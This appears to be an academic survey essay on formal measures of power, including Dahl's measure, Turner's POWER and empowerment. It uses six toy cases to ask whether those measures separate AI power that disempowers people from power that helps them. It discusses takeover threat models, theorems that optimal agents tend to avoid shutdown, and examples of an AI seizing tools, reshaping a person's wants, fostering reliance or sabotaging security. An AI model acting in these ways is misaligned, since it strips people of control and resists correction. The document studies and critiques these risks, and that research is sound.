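# Telling AI Power That Disempowers People from AI Power That Empowers Them: Formal Measures and Their Limits

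## The question, the basic tools and six test cases

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), power usually means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, tools, computing time and other people's help all give power in this sense. An AI system can gain power by building equipment that it and the people around it can all use, or by taking equipment that people already had. A rule that forbids AI systems to seek power therefore forbids building the shared equipment too, and telling them to increase their capability permits them to take equipment from people.

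An AI's power can leave people able to do more or able to do less. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward, have several formal measures of power, but it is not obvious that any of them distinguishes these two cases.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Bales (2024) asks what AI empowerment and human disempowerment mean, and what would have to be true for the first to lead to the second. Bales notes that people can gain resources in ways that affect others differently. Someone who develops a new mining technology may increase the supply of a metal for everyone, while a thief takes resources from their owner. Many cases fall in between, such as an honest purchase that leaves less for others because easily acquired stocks are limited.

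### Why the difference matters

Much of the concern about advanced AI rests on a claim about power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets the argument out in six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

1. By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans.
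2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its power.
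6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of the whole chain at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

The fourth step rests on the idea that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planner with a bad objective will tend to seek it. Carlsmith's example is an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. The agents got no reward for touching these objects, yet they learned to take control of them. Gaining power in this way often also meant taking it from the other team. For example, the hiders locked away ramps they had no use for themselves, because the seekers could have used them to climb over the hiders' defences.

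Carlsmith defines power as roughly whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, which covers both an AI that builds equipment and one that seizes it. The argument treats power-seeking as dangerous when a system seeks power in ways its designers did not intend because something is wrong with its objectives. Carlsmith grants that systems with unproblematic objectives will also have reasons to seek power. The designers' intention is a reasonable test for an engineer checking whether a system works as designed, but it is a poor guide to who loses control. For example, a designer could build an AI to seize other people's tools, and the seizure would then be intended.

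Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes this step of the argument. The claim that an agent would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity is much stronger than the claim that power would help it reach its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent that seeks power in the technical sense might want it for the sake of humanity, or to save the whales.

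Bales finds that the simplest version of the argument uses "power" in two senses. Dominating another agent necessarily leaves that agent with less power, but gaining the power to achieve things does not necessarily take power from anyone. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients gain as well. So "AI will gain power" does not by itself imply "people will lose it". Bales does think there are ways to fill the gap, since an AI might acquire its abilities by taking scarce resources, or use them afterwards to control people. Carlsmith's conclusion therefore remains possible, but getting from the fourth step of the argument to the fifth requires a measure of what people have lost, as well as a measure of the AI's power.

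The same gap appears in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, in which Heitzig and Potham (2026) design an objective that directs an AI to increase human power. They expect that such an AI might gain even more power for itself. For example, it might do research and report its findings to people, but only the AI might understand some of them well enough to use them. Heitzig and Potham call it "debatable" whether this is a problem if human power is rising too.

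### States, policies and value

Most of the formal work starts from a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of acting over time. A *state* describes the situation at one moment. A furniture maker's state might include which tools are in the workshop, how much timber is left and how much of the current chair is finished. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, such as cutting a board or ordering more wood. For every state and action, the model gives the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities don't depend on what happened earlier. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state.

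A *reward* is a number that the model attaches to a state, or to an action taken in a state. Rewards stand in for goals: a furniture maker who wants a table gets a high reward in states where the table is finished. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, a reward one step away counts γ times its face value, a reward two steps away γ² times, and so on. The *value* of a policy from a given state is the average discounted total of the rewards it collects:

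V = average of [R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …],

where R(s₀) is the reward in the starting state, R(s₁) the reward one step later, and so on.

Suppose the furniture maker can finish a stool now, for a single reward of 5, or a table three steps from now, for a single reward of 8. With γ at 0.9, the table is worth 8 × 0.729, or about 5.8, so the best policy is to make the table. With γ at 0.8, the table is worth only 8 × 0.512, or about 4.1, so the best policy is to make the stool, just because the agent is less patient. A convenient measure of patience is 1/(1 − γ), the value of receiving a reward of 1 at every step forever. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

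Patience can affect whether an agent seeks power, because gaining power often means giving something up now for a later benefit. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser that can use its messages to make a person rely on it more. In one worked example, the adviser's best policy never builds up reliance if a session lasts fifteen rounds, but does if it lasts sixteen.

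The highest value that any policy can achieve from a state measures how well an agent in that state can pursue one goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) defines POWER by averaging this value over many possible goals.

### Information and games

A second family of measures counts information instead of reward. The unit is the bit, the amount of information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. *Mutual information* between an action and the state that follows is the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state:

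I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

Here H(S′) is an observer's uncertainty about the next state before learning the action, and H(S′ | A) is the average uncertainty that remains after learning it. An uncertainty in bits is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all possible states, where p is the probability of each state.

Suppose a person has two buttons and presses each half the time. The left button lights a red lamp and the right button lights a green one. An observer who doesn't know which button she pressed has 1 bit of uncertainty about which lamp is lit. Learning the button removes all of it, so the mutual information between button and lamp is 1 bit. If both buttons light the red lamp, the mutual information is zero. If each button lights its own lamp nine times in ten and the other lamp otherwise, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain after the observer learns the button, so the mutual information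 is about 0.53 bits.

The mutual information also depends on her habits. If both buttons work perfectly but she always presses the left one, the observer already knows the lamp will be red, so the mutual information is zero. It measures how much information her presses do carry, while what researchers call empowerment measures how much they could carry if she used the buttons in the most informative way. With k buttons that each reliably light a different lamp, empowerment is log₂ k bits.

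In a *constant-sum game*, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one player's gain is the others' loss. Two people who share a machine for ten hours a day play such a game if each cares only about their own hours of use. If the total is zero, the game is zero-sum. Subtracting five hours from each person's payoff would make the machine example zero-sum. People often describe power as zero-sum, but Bales warns that this requires a common unit for what one side gains and the other loses, and the two may not be the same kind of thing.

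Zero-sum games can also be used to calculate the worst case. To find what a person can secure whatever an AI does, we treat the AI as an opponent whose only aim is to keep her payoff low. The best payoff she can still achieve is her *guaranteed value*. Oberman defines human power this way. The guarantee holds whether or not the AI is actually hostile.

### The six cases

A measure is easier to judge on small cases where people already have a view of the right answer. In the six cases below, a woman has a project that can end in exactly one of eight outcomes. She might be a furniture maker with one commission and eight possible designs. She can reach four of the outcomes using her own means, meaning that for each of the four she has a policy that is certain to bring it about. An AI system has a separate project, also with eight possible outcomes, and can reach four. The two projects do not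 compete.

This starting position is the baseline. Disempowerment always means a fall in someone's power from a stated baseline, by a stated measure. If a case does not mention the AI's own project, the AI still reaches four outcomes in that project.

| Case | What happens | Outcomes open to the person | Outcomes of the AI's own project | Ordinary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Shared equipment extends what both can do, and the AI cannot take hers back | 4 → 8 | 4 → 8 | She gains power |
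| Seizure | The AI takes her tools | 4 → 2 | 4 → 8 | She loses power |
| Revocable service | She gives up her own means; the AI carries out whichever outcome she names, but could impose any of the eight | 4 → 8, while the AI complies | 4 | Disputed |
| Menu control | The AI decides which four of the eight are open to her | 4, of the AI's choosing | 4 | The AI has gained power over her |
| Changed wants | All eight are open, but the AI has altered her wants so that she always picks the same one | 4 → 8 | 4 | Disputed |
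| Bystander | The AI helps a user, and a neighbour with a like project loses by it | User 4 → 8, neighbour 4 → 2 | 4 | The user gains power, the neighbour loses it |

Tool and Seizure are the pair from the opening. In both, the AI's own project goes from four reachable outcomes to eight, so a measure based only on that project gives them the same score. In Tool, the AI has no control over the person's equipment, and she can now do twice as much as before. Someone who distrusts capable AI in general may still feel uneasy about Tool, since an AI that can do more could turn on her later.

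In Menu control she still has four options, but the AI now determines which four, as her own tools used to. There are seventy ways to choose four designs out of eight, and if the AI leaves out the one she wanted, she cannot have it. Few people mind that a shopkeeper decides what to stock, because they can go to other shops, but she has no other source of designs.

In Bystander, unlike in Seizure, the AI is doing its job. Its user is better off, so measuring only the user's power would not reveal the problem. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) describes an experiment in a simulated environment, in which an AI assistant helped one agent while another, the bystander, was present. The bystander lost power in between 27% and 96% of the 400 randomly generated layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and its objective.

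People disagree about Revocable service, in which she willingly handed over her tools and can now have any of the eight designs by asking. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, does not count voluntary transfers of power to AI as a loss of control. In that essay, an AI has "gone rogue" only when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended. Bales borrows a similar example from the philosopher Amy Allen: a basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good, and it would be odd to say the coach disempowers them.

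Oberman takes the opposite side, holding that what counts is what the other party could do at will, even if it never does it. This AI could impose any outcome it liked. The comparison with the coach is also imperfect, because players can usually leave the team, while she has given up the tools she would need to manage alone. Carlsmith accepts part of the worry, noting that power people hand over willingly makes later rogue behaviour more effective. For instance, an AI that does most of a laboratory's security work is well placed to sabotage it.

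People disagree about the Changed wants case in a different way. One can say that she has lost nothing, because every design is available and she gets the one she wants, or that the AI has settled the outcome as surely as if it had locked the other seven away. Bales counts influence on people's preferences as a way of exercising power, but not as a form of the disempowerment he calls disenfranchisement, in which humans lose their say over the course of civilisation. Oberman distinguishes a person with "goals intact and hands tied" from one who is free to act but whose goals someone has changed, and analyses only the first, leaving the second to future work.

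Teachers and friends change what people want all the time, often with general approval, so a change in her wants does not by itself show that the AI did something wrong. Much seems to depend on how the AI changed them. Asking her would not settle the matter, because her answer would depend on the wants the AI had already changed.

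## Power to act and power over others

Political theorists have long disagreed about whether power is the ability to do things or the ability to make other people do things. An AI system can gain either kind, so anyone defining a formal measure has to specify which kind it tracks.

### Dahl's definition and measure

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl defined power precisely enough to quantify it. He starts with a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. A police officer who sends the traffic down a side street does have power over the drivers, because they would otherwise have gone straight on. In general, A's power over B is the extent to which A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. Dahl had only people and human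 institutions in mind, but the definition also works when A is an AI.

A description of someone's power, according to Dahl, should cover four things. The *base* is what A can draw on, such as a US president's veto. The *means* are what A does with it, such as threatening to use the veto. The *scope* is the set of B's responses that A can affect. The *amount* is how much A changes the probability of a response:

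M = p₁ − p₂,

where p₁ is the probability that B responds if A acts, and p₂ is the probability that B responds if A does not. Suppose the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes if the president appeals for it on television and a 0.1 chance if he doesn't. Then M is 0.3.

Dahl's other example is a student who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks the student to read it, the chance stays at 1%, so M is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail the student, the chance rises to 99%, so M is 0.98. M does not depend on what A intended, and it can be negative, as when a father asks his son to stay home and mow the lawn and the boy goes swimming instead.

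In practice, p₂ is hard to estimate because nobody observes what would have happened otherwise. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 senators by how well their votes matched what the Senate decided between 1946 and 1954. A senator who guessed the majority's view and voted with it would rank near the top, even though the Senate would then have power over him. Dahl calls this the problem of the chameleon. The same problem would arise with an AI that predicts which design a person will choose and then recommends it. From the records alone, nobody could tell that AI from one whose advice she always follows.

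To compute M for the six test cases, we assume that the woman is equally likely to want any of the eight designs, and that she picks at random from those available to her if her favourite is not among them. She can make only designs 1 to 4 with her own tools, so her starting probabilities are 1/4 for each of these and 0 for each of the others. For each case, the table shows the group of designs whose probability the AI raises most, using these starting probabilities as p₂.

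| Case | What the AI does | Designs made more likely | p₂ | p₁ | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Supplies shared equipment | 5 to 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Seizure | Takes her tools for designs 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Revocable service | Makes whatever she names | 5 to 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Revocable service | Imposes design 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Menu control | Offers only designs 5 to 8 | 5 to 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
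| Changed wants | Makes her want design 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bystander, user | Helps | 5 to 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bystander, neighbour | Leaves only designs 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

M does well on Menu control and Changed wants, where a count of open designs shows no loss. But Tool and Seizure both score 0.5, because M registers only that she does something she would not otherwise have done. In Tool she makes new designs because she now can, and in Seizure she makes the old ones more often because she has nothing else.

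### Is power over a kind of power to?

Dahl's definition concerns *power over* others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005) traces the other tradition, *power to* act, to Thomas Hobbes, who defined a person's power as his present means to get some future good. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin supports this reading by noting that "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which both mean to be able. The philosopher Peter Morriss also treats power as an ability, and keeps "power over" for the narrow case of someone whose main aim is to push others around. An agent can have an ability without using it, so on this view a measure should cover what an agent could do as well as what it does.

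Several theorists hold that power over others is just one kind of power to act, the ability to impose one's will on others. In Keith Dowding's version, *outcome power* is the ability to bring about outcomes and *social power* is the ability to bring them about by deliberately changing other people's incentives, so anyone with social power also has outcome power. *Power and luck* (2012) criticises this version. Pitkin thinks power to act and power over others are different concepts that no single account should merge.

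Pamela Pansardi argues that power to and power over describe the same social facts, because nearly any ability a person has in society depends on what others do or allow. A furniture maker can sell a chair only if a merchant supplies timber and a customer pays. Morriss replies that this point concerns how much people depend on each other and does not change the meaning of "power". Morriss seems right about the word, but Pansardi's point still matters for measurement, because a model that leaves out the merchant and the customer will overstate what the furniture maker can do alone.

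Even if power over others is a kind of power to act, combining the two into one score loses information. In Revocable service, the AI can reach four outcomes in its own project and impose any of eight in hers, which makes 32 combinations. An AI that could reach 32 outcomes in its own project but had no control over hers would get the same score.

Arash Abizadeh's *The Grammar of Social Power* offers a more useful way to describe power. He objects that Weber's tradition looks only at power against resistance, when people also get things done with others' help. Kolodny (2023) explains in *Partners and Patients* that Abizadeh describes an agent's power over a type of outcome by naming whose assistance the agent has and whose resistance the agent can overcome. In Tool, the woman can reach all eight designs whether the AI helps or resists her. In Revocable service, she can reach all eight with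 its help but none against its resistance.

Power over people may be welcome or beneficial to them, as *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* points out. The student who reads the book under threat may be glad of it later, and a doctor who talks a patient into finishing a course of antibiotics changes the patient's behavior for the patient's own good.

De Luca (2023), in *Power Relations in Game Theory*, models A's power over B as the weight that B gives to A's payoff when deciding what to do. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and five years each if both betray. If only one betrays, he goes free and the other serves six years. Each serves less time by betraying, whatever the other does, so two selfish prisoners serve five years each. If one is under the other's power and weighs both sentences equally, he stays silent while the other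 betrays him. He then serves six years instead of five, and the other goes free. If each gives a third of the weight to the other's sentence, both stay silent and serve one year instead of five, so both gain from having power over each other.

Power to act can also harm others. A furniture maker who learns to work twice as fast gains only an ability. But if she uses it to sell more chairs in a town that buys a fixed number each year, other makers will sell fewer.

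### Whether one side's gain is the other's loss

The German sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out his will "despite resistance", as quoted in *The four dimensions of power* (2020). This definition ties power to conflict but doesn't require the loser to lose as much as the winner gains. The sociologist C. Wright Mills argued in *The Power Elite* (1956) that real power in the United States was passing to a small and irresponsible class. Another sociologist, Talcott Parsons, objected that Mills treated power as zero-sum, as something one group uses to get what it wants by stopping another from getting what it wants.

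Read (2011), in *Is Power Zero-sum or Variable-sum?*, finds the idea that power is zero-sum in ancient China, in Thucydides and in present-day theories of international relations. Hobbes also wrote that power is simply the excess of one man's power over another's. Read points out that Hobbes's general definition of power, present means to a future good, does not imply that power is zero-sum. That conclusion comes from Hobbes's picture of a world without trust or enforceable law, where striking first is the safest plan.

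Parsons compared power to wealth, which people have to produce before anyone can divide it, so one side's gain is the other's loss only when the total is fixed. A bank takes deposits and lends them out, and if the investments go well, the whole economy grows. In the same way, citizens commit to obeying a government, which can then do things that none of them could do alone. Parsons's example of growth in power is the New Deal, which expanded the US government's economic role in the 1930s. Total power can also shrink, as deposits do in a bank run, and his example is the loss of trust during the McCarthyism of the 1950s.

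Hannah Arendt departed further from the usual meaning by defining power as people's ability to act together. It belongs to the group and disappears when the group disperses, so she treats it more as something a group has or lacks than as something it has in degrees. She also held that power and violence are opposites. Read finds this hard to reconcile with her own examples, such as the Vietnamese guerrillas, whom she credits with power because they were well organised but who also used violence very effectively.

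Read concludes that the zero-sum view is wrong as a general claim but that nobody has worked out a good replacement. The zero-sum view's main fault is that it counts only the conflict in a relationship as power and treats the cooperation as background. In a working democracy, for example, the losers of an election accept defeat because the rules leave them able to win the next one. Maintaining those rules takes effort from both sides, and Read counts that effort as an exercise of power.

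Read's complaint about Parsons bears directly on AI. Parsons can say that a whole system's power has grown, but not who in it has gained. Read compares this to an economist who can track national income but knows nothing about the median household. He cites Michael Mann's account of the first states, around 3000 BC. These states created great collective power, but Mann suspects that most of their people lost by it.

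The test cases have the same problem. If we add up the reachable outcomes of the woman and the AI, the total rises from 8 to 16 in Tool and from 8 to 10 in Seizure. Seizure is therefore not zero-sum by this count, and an AI told to maximise the total would take her tools.

Two parties' power over each other can also rise together, as the international relations scholar David Baldwin noted. By Dahl's measure, M, this happens in revocable service, where an AI serves a person but can stop. The AI makes whichever design she requests, so M is 1 for her power over the AI. The AI can also determine which design she gets, so M is 1 for its power over her. The scores are equal, but hers drops to zero when the AI stops complying.

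Morriss gives little space to whether power is zero-sum, since one person's abilities don't normally reduce another's. Read answers that the question becomes serious only for someone who cares about both power to act and power over others, and about how one agent's power over others affects what they can do. This includes anyone trying to tell Tool from Seizure.

### Lukes's three dimensions

Dahl's formula gives no way to find out what B would otherwise have done. Most people in the debate that followed assumed that B would have acted on B's own preferences or interests, so they looked for power in conflicts. Steven Lukes, in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), sorted the positions into three "dimensions". The one-dimensional view covers who wins open conflicts. The two-dimensional view adds the power to keep issues off the agenda, which Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz had described. Lukes's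 own three-dimensional view adds the power to shape what people want, so that no conflict arises. He claimed that on all three views, A exercises power over B when A affects B against B's interests. People with different values disagree about what someone's interests are, so Lukes calls power an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that no neutral definition will end the disagreement.

Lukes dropped the requirement of harm in his 2005 edition. His definition of power now includes affecting others' interests for better or worse, and he calls the harmful, unequal kind domination. Read suggests a reason for the change: oppressed people need power to challenge their oppressors, and if all power harms those under it, they can only become the new oppressors.

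Seizure is an open conflict if the woman objects. Menu control belongs to Lukes's second dimension and Changed wants to his third.

### Culp's attempt to extend Dahl's formula

Dahl's formula covers one actor who either does something or does not. Gatlen Culp, who studied AI and decision-making at MIT, tried to extend it in *Mathematical Foundations for Power Analysis*, written during a six-day research sprint. His version lets the actor choose among several means and allows for other controllers and for outcomes that come from the environment. To compare agents, it defines measures of an agent's marginal power, the power of two adversaries over each other, and the power of a coalition. Culp calls the work "exploratory, partially abandoned" and warns that some of the proofs may be wrong, so the theorems may not be reliable. The three structural limits he found in Dahl's approach are more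 useful, and simple examples confirm all three.

The framework loses information when it represents chains of means and responses. In De Luca's model, if A controls half of B's behaviour and B controls half of C's, then A controls a quarter of C's. The figure would be the same if A controlled a quarter of C's behaviour directly, so it doesn't show whether A's control depends on B. For someone who wants to protect C, it matters a great deal whether B could have refused.

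Culp also found no principled way to compare power across different domains. Dahl had already conceded this. He could get ten students to turn up for an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought no one could say who had more power without first deciding to treat the two situations as comparable. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about AI, that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals.

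M still depends on someone's choice of which actions count and who the controller is. Dahl's power over the student is zero if he can only ask politely and 0.98 if he can threaten to fail him. For an AI system, the controller might be the model, the company that runs it or the user who gave the instruction, and M can differ for each.

Culp argues that power has to be modelled as a relation between agents, and that a complete analysis must also include their utilities, or how much each agent values each outcome.

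### What a formal measure has to state

In Bystander, the combined power of the user and the neighbour rises from 8 to 10, even though the neighbour loses power. Requiring that nobody lose power would avoid this problem, but Read thinks that requirement is too strict because it would rule out any reform that takes any power from the most powerful people.

The scope of a person's power is what she has power over. Under Dahl's strictest rule, one scope is larger than another only if it contains everything in the other and something more. By this rule, the woman's scope grows in Tool, where designs 1 to 8 include her original four, and shrinks in Seizure. If the AI in Menu control replaces designs 1 to 4 with 5 to 8, neither set contains the other, so the rule can't rank them. Counting the designs would show no change, but that assumes all designs matter equally.

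**Baselines.** Dowding warns against the "blame fallacy" of inferring that if someone cannot do something, someone else must be stopping them. At the start, the woman cannot make designs 5 to 8, but nobody has taken them from her. The choice of baseline matters most in Revocable service, where she has four more designs than at the start but would have none if the AI stopped complying.

Dahl notes that the researcher has to choose a direction for M. Suppose we choose the response "she gets the design she wants". Its probability is 0.5 at the start, since she can make four of the eight designs. It rises to 1 in Tool and falls to 0.25 in Seizure, so M is now +0.5 for Tool and −0.25 for Seizure, where before the two had the same score. In Menu control, M is now zero if the AI picks the four designs without regard to her wants, even though the AI decides which designs she can have. In Changed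 wants, M is +0.5 if we go by the wants the AI gave her. If we go by her earlier wants, M is −0.375, because she has only a 1 in 8 chance of ending up with the design she would have chosen.

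## Power as average attainable value

Dahl's formula separated Tool from Seizure only once we chose to measure whether the woman gets the design she wants. Turner and colleagues' measure, POWER, includes this choice in its definition. It also counts a second-best design that is nearly as good as her favourite.

### The definition

The POWER of an agent in state s is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)].

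R is a reward function, which gives every state a reward and stands for one goal the agent might have. V\*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from state s under that goal. The average is over many reward functions, weighted by a probability distribution that the analyst must choose.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects the reward for its present state whatever it does, so that reward reflects no control over the future. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total of discounted future rewards into an average per step. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every later step gives a discounted total of 9, and multiplying by 0.1/0.9 gives 1. Without this factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

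Suppose an agent chooses once among k outcomes and then stays in the chosen one forever. Under any given goal, it picks the outcome with the highest reward, r. Then V\*(s) is R(s) + γr/(1 − γ), and subtracting and rescaling leaves just r. POWER is therefore the average of the highest of k rewards. If the rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, they cut that interval into k + 1 gaps with the same average length. Only one gap lies above the highest reward, so

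POWER = k/(k + 1).

This gives 0.5 for a single outcome, 0.667 for two, 0.8 for four and 0.889 for eight. Each extra outcome adds less than the one before, because the agent already has a good chance of finding something it likes.

POWER also depends on timing. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can stay in its present state or visit a second one, but it must return immediately from the second. With γ at 0.9, its POWER is only about 0.59, because it can occupy the second state at most every other step. A free choice between two lasting outcomes would give 0.667.

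POWER also gives little weight to setbacks that are easy to undo. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. With γ at 0.99, a furniture maker who could get her stolen tools back in one step would lose at most 0.01 POWER from the theft.

### What the theorems prove

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. The blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives the example of a clown who steals millions from organised crime and then burns the money. Stealing the money seeks POWER, but burning it gives that POWER up, so it makes little sense to ask whether the clown was seeking power overall.

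The theorems concern how often such actions are optimal. For example, an AI might have to choose between a left path that leads to two final outcomes and a right path that leads to four different ones. If a reward function makes the left path best, swapping the rewards of the two outcomes on the left with those of two outcomes on the right makes the right path best. Each reward function that favours the left path therefore has its own partner that favours the right, so among all the ways of reassigning the same rewards, at least as many favour the right path as the left. If the rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, and the AI is rewarded only for the final outcome, the right path is best two-thirds of the time.

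Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for MDPs with the necessary symmetry. The futures open to the agent after one action must include a copy of those open after the other, with some states swapped in pairs. If the agent also cannot reach either set of futures by another route, the action with more options is optimal for "most" reward functions, at every discount factor. "Most" means that, among the ways of reassigning any reward function's values among states, at least as many favour the action with more options as favour the other. This count gives every reassignment the same weight, however likely anyone is to build an AI with those rewards.

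A looser symmetry is enough for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. Such an agent tends to avoid any single state it could never leave if it could settle in several others instead. Many models represent shutdown as such a state, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. In Pac-Man, for instance, death leads to a single "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting situations.

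However, optimal agents do not always seek POWER. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the higher-POWER action is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

Real AI systems rarely behave optimally, which limits how far these results apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if every parameter that makes it favour A can be permuted into one that makes it favour B, for example by swapping which outcomes get which rewards. If n such permutations are available and never produce the same parameter twice, then at least n times as many parameters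 favour B as favour A.

In their Pac-Man example, the player can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is best in two of the six possible orders, and survival in the other four. This kind of result can hold even if the agent doesn't maximise anything. An agent that picks an outcome at random also survives more often than not, since two of the three outcomes involve survival. The theorem does not apply to a "stubborn" agent that chooses death whatever its parameter, because that agent is not retargetable.

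Turner and Tadepalli suspect that more useful training methods will be more retargetable, because people want systems they can direct to many tasks. If so, the tendency would get stronger as AI improves. But a system that refused to take people's tools, whatever its task, would be stubborn in the technical sense but could still be useful for many tasks.

None of these theorems distinguishes building from taking. Suppose an AI can reach eight outcomes in its own project either by making shared equipment or by seizing the woman's tools. If the two sets of futures are otherwise alike, each contains a copy of the other, so the theorems rank neither above the other. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They add that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" seeking POWER disempowers others. Answering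 that requires a model that measures the POWER of more than one agent.

### Whether the theorems predict what AI will do

Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three increasingly strong claims about power. *Goal realisation* is the claim that power would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably seek power to some degree. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim, much stronger than the first, that agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for existential risk needs catastrophic goal pursuit, but in Thorstad's view the theorems establish at most that agents will tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown.

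In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow makes a similar distinction. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Gallow also asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were drawn at random. He finds biases towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later, but no general bias towards acquiring resources or surviving. Having more choices later can coincide with gaining power over people, but it need not. Thorstad reports Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might reduce an AI's options, since it could leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

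Thorstad also objects to counting reassigned reward functions. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more reassignments that favour crime, but hardly makes him more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, the share of reassigned reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown is not the probability that a trained AI will avoid it. That probability depends on how people train the AI.

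Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They grant that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but argue that it may be hard to find one that does not reward bad forms of power-seeking. They may well be right, but the theorems do not prove this claim about the difficulty of design.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, and that such models make AI agents wise enough to overpower humanity yet too simple to understand or care why they shouldn't. The 2022 generalisation partly answers the second objection, since it covers many procedures more complicated than plain reward maximisation. It does not settle whether the systems people build will have moral commitments that hold across tasks.

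Turner later became one of the theory's harsher critics. In May 2023 he added a note to the top of the blog post, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims" and "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objects that it gives an unrealistic picture of the role of reward. Rewards determine how a system's parameters change during training, but the trained system need not have reward as its goal. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It collected keys and ignored the chests when placed where keys were plentiful. A theorem about what is optimal under the training reward would be little help in predicting that agent's behavior.

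These objections all concern predictions of what an AI will do. POWER can still be used to compare two situations a person might be in. The reward functions then represent goals she might have, and the comparison doesn't require training her on them or assuming that she seeks power.

### POWER in the test cases

To compute the test cases, we give each of the eight outcomes in each project an independent uniform reward and treat each project as a single lasting choice. We measure the AI's POWER over its own project only.

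| Case | AI's POWER | Person's POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tool | 0.889 | 0.889 |
| Seizure | 0.889 | 0.667 |
| Revocable service | 0.8 | 0.889, while the AI complies |
| Menu control | 0.8 | 0.8, if the menu is independent of her goals |
| Changed wants | 0.8 | 0.889 |
| Bystander | 0.8 | User 0.889, neighbour 0.667 |

The AI's POWER rises by the same amount in Tool and Seizure, but the person's POWER differs between the two. POWER also shows the neighbour's loss in Bystander, but only if someone thinks to compute it for the neighbour.

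POWER handles the other three cases less well. In Revocable service she scores as high as in Tool, although she has given up her own means. POWER treats the AI as part of the environment, so the AI's compliance is a probability in the model. Suppose the AI complies with probability p and otherwise imposes a design without regard to her wants, which is worth 0.5 to her on average. Her POWER is then 0.889p + 0.5(1 − p), which is above the baseline of 0.8 when p is more than about 0.77. By this measure she gains from handing over her tools even with a one in five chance that the AI will ignore her.

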